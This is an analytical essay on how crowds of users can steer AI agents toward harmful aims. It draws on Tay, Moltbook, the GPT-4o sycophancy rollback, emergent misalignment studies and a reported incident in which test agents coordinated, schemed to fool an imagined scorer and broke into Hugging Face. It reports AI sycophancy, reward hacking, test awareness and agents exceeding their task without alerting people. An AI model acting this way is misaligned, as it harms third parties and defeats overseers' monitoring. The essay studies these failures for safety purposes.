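Developers who still wanted chatbots to learn from the public needed a way to ignore such people. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) describes early work on separating helpful users from trolls. In a sample of BlenderBot 3's conversations, paid reviewers judged 31 per cent of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42 per cent of those, or about 13 per cent of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. A good troll filter might have protected Tay, but it would not catch Ada, Ben and Cal, who would all pass as helpful.

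Someone who intends harm may not need anyone else's help. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user's feedback can change how a model behaves for everyone.

### Who controls the accounts on Moltbook

Counting Moltbook's agents exaggerates how large its crowd was compared with the one that met Tay. The site had more than 1.5 million registered agents within about two weeks of its launch, but *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) notes that a security company traced them to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. The site had left its agents' access keys exposed, so an outsider could post under an agent's name. Researchers at Zenity Labs, quoted in The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents*, called the activity "fully consistent with human-controlled automation".

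*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) estimates how many accounts acted by themselves from the timing of their posts. Agents on Moltbook wake at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person stepped in. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed the 15 per cent of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 55 per cent with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

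The method probably misses many autonomous agents. If an agent wakes every four hours and has the same chance, p, of posting each time, its ratio will be √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. An agent that posted a quarter of the time would have a ratio of 0.87 and count as unclear, even if its owner never touched it. An outage could also raise a regular agent's ratio.

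Li's findings about particular episodes are stronger evidence against the idea of a spontaneous crowd. Moltbook became famous for agents that seemed to discover their own consciousness, start a religion and declare war on humanity. Li traced six of these viral themes to the accounts that started them. None began with a clearly autonomous agent, and four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement. Li also found that four accounts, posting within fractions of a second of each other, had written 32 per cent of all the comments.

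Some of the malicious activity was just as concentrated. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, classified 228,684 posts and found 18 per cent of them toxic, manipulative or malicious. Two accounts, probably under one person's control, produced 7,179 harmful posts on a single day, including 4,999 in one minute. Tran reports that one actor was behind most of the prompt injection that researchers observed on the site. (Prompt injection is text written so that a model will mistake it for an instruction.)

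This evidence against the second premise is weaker than it first appears. The two busiest accounts produced about a sixth of the harmful posts that 10a Labs found, and more than 34,000 came from other accounts. Human involvement by itself doesn't rule out a crowd either, because 17,000 people who nudge their agents for 17,000 different reasons are still a crowd. 10a Labs makes a similar point, that instructions can spread from agent to agent and lead to outcomes "that no single human directly controls".

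The people who run Moltbook may have steered the agents more than any voter did. By default, agents download a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and work through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's instruction files with the agents' behaviour. New limits on posting changed that behaviour at once, while agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist. A trend on Moltbook may therefore come from a change to the checklist rather than from the crowd.

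So the objection holds for Tay and much of what made Moltbook famous. It doesn't refute the premise, which needs only one genuine case. GPT-4o may be one, since nothing in OpenAI's accounts of it suggests that the users who rated its answers were working together. But after Tay and Moltbook, anyone who says that a crowd steered an agent should be able to show that no individual or organised group did it.

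### Taking away one participant

One way to check is to remove one participant's feedback at a time, leave everything else as it was, and ask whether the aim would still have formed. If it would have formed in every case, it didn't depend on any one participant.

The three readers fail this test. Without Ada, the votes on publishing the name and publishing the employer each tie at one to one. If a tie counts as a no, only the call for complaints passes, and the agent never puts the three steps together. Removing Ben or Cal also prevents this, though a different step passes each time. Each reader was therefore necessary to an outcome that none of them wanted, so a crowd can fail the test even when nobody in it intends the harm.

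The result depends on the number of people. With two readers of each kind, every step wins by four votes to two, and it would still win by at least three to two if any one person stayed away. Six people are therefore enough to produce a harmful plan that none of them approves and none could have prevented by not voting.

Tay poses the opposite problem, because it passes the test although its attackers meant to corrupt it. There were probably enough attackers that any one could have stayed away without making much difference. The solution is to count people who share a plan as one participant. Tay would then probably fail the test, since it might well have stayed harmless without the group. Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident, though with a different public and under different rules. It is also doubtful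 that Tay had acquired any aim, since much of what it posted was plain repetition.

If an agent's harmful aim survives the removal of any one person's feedback, that doesn't prove everyone was innocent either. Suppose two people who have never met each set out to corrupt the agent, and the feedback from one of them would have been enough. Removing one person's feedback leaves the other's, so the agent still takes on the aim. An investigator therefore has to look into motives separately.

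| Case | Could one participant's absence have prevented the result? | Did anyone intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben and Cal | Yes | No |
| Two readers of each kind | No | No |
| Tay, with the attackers counted as one | Probably | Yes |
| Two independent saboteurs | No | Yes |

Small groups without a plan are harder to judge. In the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and they were also the users the model harmed. Without them, training would not have rewarded that encouragement, but any one of them probably made little difference. It would be a mistake to count them as one participant, because they shared a weakness but had no common plan.

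A few people can also change a result by voting tactically. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, red beat blue by 7 points to 6, although three of the five preferred blue. If two of those three had falsely ranked red last, red would have dropped to 5 points and blue would have won. They would have been trying to influence the model, but only towards the colour that most of the group preferred.

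One person can have a large influence on an agent without intending harm, just by voting early. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Muchnik and colleagues (2013), in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32 per cent more likely. Whoever votes first may therefore largely decide what an agent learns from a post. Where most posts get no votes, as on Moltbook, one upvote may be the only feedback the agent gets.

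Tran describes early research in which a small, committed group of agents overturned the conventions of a larger group once the smaller one passed a critical size. Every member is necessary for the change when the committed group is just above that size, but no single member is when the group is well above it, even though the members' intentions are the same in both cases.

To run the test on a real model, a developer would have to retrain it without one person's feedback. The developer couldn't do this for each of several million users, but could divide them at random into a hundred groups and retrain the model without each group in turn. If the harmful tendency appeared in every version, it probably didn't depend on any single user.

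That conclusion would hold only if each person had one account. Someone with 88 accounts, the average on Moltbook, would have some in most of the hundred groups, and leaving out one group would remove only a fraction of that person's influence. The developer has to leave out all of a person's accounts at once, which is possible only if the platform's operators know who owns each account.

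## Why safety checks miss harm built from many small inputs

Developers designed most of their safety checks to catch malicious users or the developers' own mistakes. The third premise is that such checks often miss crowd steering, so it matters why each check fails and whether the same reason would apply to other agents. The fullest evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its April 2025 GPT-4o update. The update went through four kinds of check before release.

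### Tests before release

OpenAI tested each new model's abilities and safety, had in-house experts try it, and ran a trial with a small number of users. According to OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. The company also measured hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, mainly to track progress, but had no launch test for sycophancy.

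To test for malicious use, a tester makes a harmful request, such as asking for help with a crime, and checks that the model refuses. This assumes that harm starts with a harmful request, but a model can also flatter a user who asks something innocent. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked the updated model whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. The model replied that it had potential, and a test for misuse would find nothing wrong with that exchange.

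OpenAI could have closed this gap by testing for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged it. A developer who thinks of a harmful trait in advance can usually test for it.

Tests before release are also reliable only if people use the same system that the developer tested, and this limitation is harder to fix. An agent with memory and instruction files keeps changing after release. The planning agent would have passed any test on its first day, when it had no notes about the clerk. To test what it became, someone would have had to repeat the tests with three months of its notes in place.

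### Trials with a sample of users

In a user trial, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The assumption is that a model people like is also good for them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries of *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They write that engineers made many versions of the April update and tried out a handful that had scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

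This result was weak evidence that HH was safe, because users' approval had also helped to train it. Training had already pushed the model towards whatever users reward, including flattery, and the trial then measured much the same kind of approval.

Suppose one in five updates makes a model more flattering without making it better. If an independent test passes 90 per cent of good updates and 20 per cent of flattering ones, only about 5 per cent of the updates that pass will be flattering. But if flattering updates pass a user trial as often as good ones, one in five of the updates that pass will still be flattering. And if users like flattery so much that 95 per cent of flattering updates pass and only 80 per cent of good ones do, the share rises to 23 per cent, so passing the trial is slight evidence that an update is flattering.

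A trial can still show whether real users like the result. This is useful because the reward model only predicts what users will like, and training can exploit its mistakes. But the trial can't reveal errors that the users themselves make.

OpenAI also used the trial to choose between versions, which adds another round of selection for approval. If sycophancy correlates at 0.5 with approval among five versions, the most popular one will be about 0.6 standard deviations more sycophantic than the average version.

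Flattery can increase return visits as well as ratings, so return visits may not be a more independent measure. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more, but the study does show that frequent use is a poor sign that a product is good for someone.

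The in-house experts were the most independent check, because they judged the model against OpenAI's principles and their own sense of how it should behave. Some of them said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. If the employees are right, the problem was mainly that OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval, and less that its checks missed the sycophancy.

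Any agent has the same weakness if its operator uses approval both to train it and to judge it, as Cursor partly did with its coding agent.

### Detection of abusive accounts

In early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Investigations of this kind depend on the people responsible for harm behaving differently from everyone else.

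In crowd steering, each account can look normal. In the earlier example, users gave a thumbs-up to 55 per cent of the flattering replies they rated and 50 per cent of the plain ones. Someone who rated 20 flattering replies would approve 11 on average, one more than someone with no taste for flattery, and that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. But across a million ratings, the five-point gap is about 100 times the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

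A developer could therefore look for the preference for flattery in the pooled ratings before training on them. But they would first have to sort the replies into flattering and plain ones, which they would only think to do if they already suspected flattery.

Account checks work against a few people who behave unusually. They would probably have caught many of the people who attacked Tay, and the two Moltbook accounts that produced thousands of harmful posts in a day. But they would find nothing suspicious about Ada, Ben and Cal, the three readers whose separate votes led an agent to expose a critic.

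### Human approval of single actions

Many agents ask a person for permission before taking an important step. This assumes that the person is paying attention and that anything harmful about the step is visible when the agent proposes it.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) dispute the first assumption. Agents produce plans, reasoning and results faster than people can read them. People who face one request after another stop looking closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a recommendation they see before forming their own view. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that discourage scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this last problem as a risk and don't report a case of it.

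Crowd steering also undermines the second assumption. An attentive supervisor could have approved each of the three steps against the critic for the same reasons the readers did, because the harm came from the steps in combination.

But some harmful steps are obvious on their own. A hobbyist who had to approve every post would probably have stopped the planning agent from publishing the clerk's address. MJ Rathbun's operator, who denied reading the post attacking Shambaugh before it appeared, might have stopped it too.

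OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows where asking for permission helps most. OpenAI gave models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and tempting mistakes, with and without a policy on when to stop and ask the user. GPT-5.6 Sol is the older of the two models in the table.

| Share of tasks with an unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
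|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions but a smaller share of its data leaks, and it made almost no difference to Astra's leaks. One likely reason is that a payment is easy to recognise as something that needs permission, whereas a leak may be one sentence in an ordinary message. Most of the steps by which a crowd steers an agent are probably also hard to recognise.

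### Monitoring after release

The rollback of the GPT-4o update is the best example of an ordinary check that worked. Complaints from many users helped end a problem that a crowd had helped cause, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version within three days of completing the release.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) think OpenAI was lucky that this problem spread so easily online. The flattery affected all sorts of users, and examples were funny or shocking. Likes and reposts on X gave a rough count of how many people objected.

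At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives and partners who had developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update couldn't fully explain them. OpenAI did not respond to these reports as quickly or as publicly. Dai and colleagues suspect that individual stories put less pressure on the company than many similar posts, though they acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to fix.

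Monitoring works best when a change is sudden and there is a healthy earlier version to compare it with. OpenAI didn't clearly have one, because the version it restored, from late March, was also too sycophantic by Altman's account. Since March, Altman and other leaders had been getting strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had.

A gradual change can escape an alarm. If an alarm sounds only when complaints rise by 20 per cent in a week, complaints that grow by 5 per cent a week will double in about 14 weeks without setting it off. An agent that edits its own notes a little at a time could easily change this slowly.

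OpenAI now monitors much more of what its models do, including every use of Astra that involves tools. In a comparison on 54,218 simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times at its second-highest severity level or above. The second-highest level covered behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". That definition works well for an agent that deletes someone's files without asking, but less well for flattery, which the user may welcome.

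### Behaviour tests in 2026

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory answers to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent.

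OpenAI now also simulates long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with a difficult user whose messages depend on the model's replies. Judges assess every reply, so problems that build up gradually are easier to find. GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on all three subjects.

In August 2026, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT even though these tests and a trial with real users had given conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe replies in the simulated self-harm conversations rose from 3.3 per cent in the previous model to 9.9 per cent in the new one. The trial found no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the results differed.

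This resembles the April 2025 decision, since good trial results again outweighed a warning from another source. But the August trial measured bad replies, not just approval, so it was a more independent check. The simulated conversations were also deliberately hard, so their failure rates don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. The document has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results.

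In a published comparison, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer who tests only for flattery could end up with a needlessly harsh model. Anthropic's standard safety tests also cover users' wellbeing, and Claude Mythos 5.1's overall results on these tests were mixed compared with the previous version's.

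A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, and found references to being tested in the model's reasoning in 41 per cent of samples at one high setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's aims. The problem could be worse with a model that seeks approval, because it might work out what the testers want and behave that way.

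Another of OpenAI's tests comes closer to measuring drift. In September 2026 the company launched "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra. In the test, OpenAI gave a dot one task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, while the limits of its authority changed without anyone telling it. OpenAI found moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6 per cent of runs with five middle tasks and 19.7 per cent of runs with ten. It found no severe violations.

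A longer run gives an agent more chances to go wrong, but this may not explain the whole increase. If every task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6 per cent over seven tasks would imply about 14 per cent over twelve. The observed rate was higher, which could be chance, or the agent may become less careful as its history grows. No audience rewarded violations in the test, so it measures a tendency that a crowd might exploit rather than crowd steering itself.

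Even a good launch test helps only if someone is willing to act on a bad result. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

### Separate results for vulnerable users

An average can hide serious harm to a small group. If a model encourages dangerous behaviour in 75 per cent of conversations with 2 per cent of its users, and never does so with anyone else, its overall rate is only 1.5 per cent. Reporting results separately for vulnerable users would make the problem obvious.

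OpenAI has started to do this for one group, users under 18, whose results it first reported separately in its August 2026 document. The new model gave safe replies in 81 per cent of difficult conversations about eating disorders, up from 64 per cent for the previous version.

Age is an unusually convenient way to divide users because companies already try to estimate it. Dividing them by mental health is harder. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, which would be about 560,000 people across ChatGPT but only seven in a trial of 10,000. A company would have to examine very private conversations to find them. The group at risk may be much larger, though. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that studies suggest 5 to 15 per cent of people could be prone to delusional thinking.

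Simulated users avoid the privacy problem, but they represent only the kinds of vulnerability someone thought to simulate. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to target users by the colour of their belongings, a trait developers would be unlikely to test for.

### Closing the channel or recording what changed

The simplest way to stop a crowd from steering an agent is to cut off the crowd's feedback. AI Village, a public experiment run by the charity AI Digest, did something close to this. Several AI agents, each with its own computer, work there towards shared goals and talk in a group chat. From April to August 2025, anyone watching could also write in the chat. Binksmith recalls in *How the AI Village works* that viewers got the agents unstuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them.

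The staff closed the chat to the public once newer models could work without so much help. They wanted to see what the agents would do by themselves and be confident that any strategy was the agents' own. Binksmith's account shows that viewers' messages had made it hard to tell where the agents' strategies came from, though he doesn't say that the audience had given any agent a harmful aim.

Closing the chat also took away useful help. Early agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they needed people to guide them. In early seasons, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, agents raised $2,000 for charity and organised an event in San Francisco that drew 23 people. Most commercial agents couldn't close their chat to the public, since their purpose is to serve the public.

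Even with the chat closed, a determined audience could reach the agents. The agents still browse the internet and receive emails. They need staff approval to contact a person first, but not to reply to someone who has written to them.

If a channel has to stay open, the operator can record how the agent's memory and instruction files change. AI Village's agents are encouraged to write down what they want to remember after every 40 actions, and they rewrite their memories when the memories get too long. The project has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who could compare agents' memories before and after the public chat closed. The researchers would have to account for changes in the agents' models and goals over the same period.

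A record is useful only if someone reads it and compares the right versions. A supervisor who rejects any edit that makes an agent more than 1 point harsher on some scale would still accept 20 edits of half a point each, for a total of 10 points. Comparing the current file with the original would reveal the full change. But some changes are improvements, and an operator may not be able to tell how a particular note affects behaviour. There is also a lot to read. With more than 15 agents running, Binksmith admits that "there's a great deal we ourselves don't dig into or notice".

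### Approval from people who usually disagree

Another fix changes the aggregation rule so that a reaction counts only when people who usually disagree all approve. Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add corrections to posts, works roughly this way.

Suppose 80 per cent of a town's residents dislike the planning office and 20 per cent support it. A post with a cruel joke about the clerk gets approval from 60 per cent of the critics and 10 per cent of the supporters, or 50 per cent overall. A post with a useful summary of a meeting gets 35 per cent from each group. The joke wins an ordinary vote by 50 to 35. If each post is instead given the lower of its two groups' scores, the summary wins by 35 to 10.

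This rule could protect a target who has supporters, but it would do little against flattery. ChatGPT can tell two people with opposite views that each is right, and both will click thumbs-up. The rule would also fail if both camps disliked the clerk.

It could even suppress information that only a minority needs. In the earlier example, well-off students disliked replies that mentioned grants for low-income students, so those replies would earn no reward, however useful they were to poorer students. Replies that left the grants out might earn none either. Training would then leave the model roughly as it was, which is better than teaching it to omit the grants but wouldn't teach it to help poorer students.

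The rule also needs enough ratings to show who usually disagrees with whom. On Moltbook, nearly all comments had no upvotes, so the rule would have almost no ratings to use. Organised users could also manipulate it by building a history of disagreement with accounts they secretly control.

### Pooled reports from affected people

Dai and colleagues propose a permanent way for people to report bad experiences with a particular AI system. An administrator would pool the reports, look for patterns over time and act on them. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

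The American system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines is one model for finding such harm. Doctors first noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccinations. Later analysis of pooled reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. A similar system for AI could find harm that affects a small group and never goes viral.

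Reports can be false or part of an organised campaign, and many people who are harmed will never file one. Dai and colleagues accept these objections and argue that only a working system will show how serious they are. They also worry that a developer might ignore or hide what it learns, and that an outside body might run out of money.

Another difficulty with crowd steering is that the people who encouraged the agent may be happy with it. Someone who enjoys being told they are a genius won't complain. Dai and colleagues would therefore let friends and relatives report too. One of their sample reports describes a model that spent two weeks telling the writer's partner they were a "chosen one". People who never use the agent could also report, which would give the planning clerk more of a say than a single downvote would.

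But the clerk would still be only one person, and a system that acts when many similar reports arrive could miss an agent that directs all its hostility at one target. The system would also have to act on a single report when the harm is severe. The developer would have to keep the reports out of the agent's training rewards, because otherwise the agent might learn to avoid being reported, for example by choosing targets who are unlikely to complain.

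## How much damage an agent steered by a crowd could do

The fourth premise is that an agent that gets an aim from a crowd can act on it at a large enough scale to do severe harm. Severe harm means serious injury or loss to a great many people, or damage that a society can't easily undo. The planning agent treated the clerk cruelly, but the harm it did was well short of severe.

Harm on this scale could happen in three ways. A model with hundreds of millions of users could develop the same fault in every conversation at once. A capable agent with tools and money could pursue a distorted aim. Institutions such as companies and governments could slowly start to pursue whatever AI systems are rewarded for, at the expense of the people they are supposed to serve.

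| Route | Step | Seen so far? |
|---|---|---|
| One model, many users | Users' ratings help give a popular model a harmful tendency | Probably, in GPT-4o |
| | The tendency reaches hundreds of millions of people | Yes |
| | It grows into worse behaviour than users rewarded | Only in experiments with deliberately bad data |
| | It does severe harm before the developer removes it | Not on a large scale |
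| Capable agent | An agent can do serious damage with its tools | Yes |
| | A crowd gives an agent money | Yes, Truth Terminal |
| | A crowd gives a highly capable agent a lasting harmful aim | No |
| | The agent acts on that aim before anyone stops it | No |
| Institutions | People approve of AI behaviour that weakens their own judgement | Yes, in some conversations |
| | Institutions hand work and decisions to AI systems | Partly |
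| | Institutions need people so little that they stop serving them | No |
| | People can no longer reverse the change | No |

### One fault in every conversation

*Who's in Charge?* puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week. With 800 million users, a fault that seriously harms one in 10,000 would harm 80,000 people. If those users were spread evenly over 100 unrelated models, the same fault in one model would harm 800.

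Suppose every new version of a model has a 1 per cent chance of such a fault. A round of updates then harms 800 people on average, whether there is one model or 100. With 100 models, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one is faulty, in which case the faults usually harm hundreds or low thousands of people. With a single model, 99 updates out of 100 harm nobody and the other harms 80,000. Having many models helps less if their developers all train on users' approval, because the same fault may then appear in all of them.

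Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI systems could make fewer mistakes than the people they replace and still cause bigger accidents, if they run connected systems that fail together.

GPT-4o flattered a huge number of users, but flattery does most people little harm. A fault that develops this way would probably have to become worse than anything most users reward before it caused severe harm.

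### How a narrow lesson can spread

Training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a large Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Two methods of correcting the model's internal activity as it ran reduced the rate only to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent.

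*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an explanation for why training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave more broadly. A base model learns to write in the voices of many different characters, because it has to predict text by all sorts of people. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Each training example then makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious or incompetent, so training on such code strengthens those traits in general. If the customer asked for insecure code, writing it is no sign of bad character, and the broad misbehaviour doesn't appear.

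*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers some support for this. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity shared across four unrelated kinds of bad training data and already present in the model before the bad training. Removing the pattern throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added it to a model that had never seen the bad data, misalignment rose as high as 45.4 per cent.

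Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains. The effect also varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A developer might therefore be able to tell in advance which questions are likely to produce misaligned answers.

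If Marks and colleagues are right, the effect of crowd steering depends on what sort of character would write the replies a crowd rewards. A flatterer is eager to please, which is very different from wanting to hurt anyone. But somebody who digs up a clerk's old holiday photographs for laughs is cruel, and a model trained on thousands of such posts might become cruel in other situations too. The variety of subjects that users rate could make this worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment.

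These experiments used data that researchers had chosen because it was bad, but most of what users reward is harmless or useful. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 232,000 Moltbook posts, which are closer to a crowd's ordinary output. After the heaviest training, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6 to 18.7 per cent. But the same amount of training on ordinary Reddit posts also lowered the score, from 36.6 to 21.4 per cent.

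The results on alignment were much noisier. Another model scored the answers out of 100. The average fell from 93 to 80 after a medium amount of Moltbook training but returned to 92.5 after the heaviest. With Reddit posts, it fell to 75 and recovered to 87. The margins of error on the two lowest averages were more than 15 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Without the Reddit comparison, the fall in truthfulness might have looked like proof that agents' posts corrupt models in a way that Reddit posts don't.

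Brach and colleagues tested only one model and trained on the posts, not the votes. Their experiment is therefore evidence about the effects of training on a crowd's writing, but it doesn't show whether rewarding a model for what a crowd likes would be worse.

### Characters that users carry to other models

A developer can retrain or withdraw a faulty model, but its users may not want that. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes reading through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts of people who believed they had "awakened" a character in a chatbot. Most cases began with GPT-4o. The characters had similar preoccupations, especially spirals, and many encouraged false beliefs in their users.

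Lopez found two ways users spread these characters. A "seed" is a short prompt that brings out a character of this general kind. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. A "spore" is a collection of text that defines one particular character, so a user can recreate it later or on another company's model. The chatbot itself often suggested moving the character to another model.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, but users who liked the model's behaviour campaigned for its return and led the company to restore it within days. Many of them were attached to a character that had helped them, so their campaign doesn't prove that they wanted anything harmful. Retiring the model still seems to have had some effect, since Lopez saw a marked decline in this activity from August.

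Lopez calls the characters parasitic when they harm their users and get those users to spread them. One reader objected that people who post these texts are probably making a misguided attempt to help what they take to be a conscious being in trouble, whereas a parasite's host doesn't usually volunteer. The reader compared Lopez's approach to a study of Christianity that treats the Bible as text that infects people and never mentions what Christians believe. Another reader replied that it can be useful to study how an idea spreads without asking whether it is true.

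Lopez answered that a user's good motives don't make a character any less parasitic, and that the characters had also made their users feel more important. But the objection is still a strong one. If users copy a character because they think it is conscious, changing that belief may do more good than changing the model. The analogy also makes it easy to think that the text is trying to reproduce, when people are doing the copying.

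The only large figure in Lopez's account, 1.58 million, is a rough measure of what might be at stake morally. Lopez multiplies 190 million daily ChatGPT users by one new chat a day, by GPT-4o's 65 per cent share of queries and by 128 days to get about 15.8 billion chats, then takes 0.01 per cent of that. The 0.01 per cent is a guess at how far such a character might count as a person. Lopez has no estimate of how many people came under a character's influence. The sample can't show how common the problem is either, because accounts that post obsessively about their chatbot are easier to find than ones that don't.

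The main lesson for crowd steering is that text can outlast a model. A spore doesn't contain the weights that made GPT-4o flatter people, so a better-trained model may play the character more responsibly. An agent's character file is more worrying, because an operator who moves the agent to a new model normally keeps the file.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The incident is the best evidence of how much damage agents can now do and how they behave when they influence one another, although no human crowd steered these agents.

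Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store.

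An error in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them found that it could create folders in the software store and that other agents could read the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

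Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted them and received full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that a scorer would check how they got each flag. They spent days on schemes to fool this imaginary check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the check worked. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to extract private files from a Hugging Face server. By that afternoon, another agent was running its own code there. Around 700 agents took part in total.

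Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group, sometimes under pressure from other agents. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

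The 90 per cent figure probably overstates how easily agents lead one another astray. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The board therefore brought together agents already inclined to misbehave, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched.

The agents' goal came from the test, and OpenAI's training had prepared them to pursue it in this way. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI reported that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The agents were an artificial crowd only briefly, because coordinators soon emerged and assigned work to hundreds of others, which gave the group a shared plan.

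When one approach failed, the agents tried another. OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board, and two days later agents had new ones running. But nobody has shown that the agents had a lasting aim that would appear outside such tests. Anderson argues that this offers little reassurance, because a goal that appears only in certain circumstances is dangerous if thousands of copies of a model meet those circumstances together. If that is right, crowd steering could do severe harm without meeting the first premise in full.

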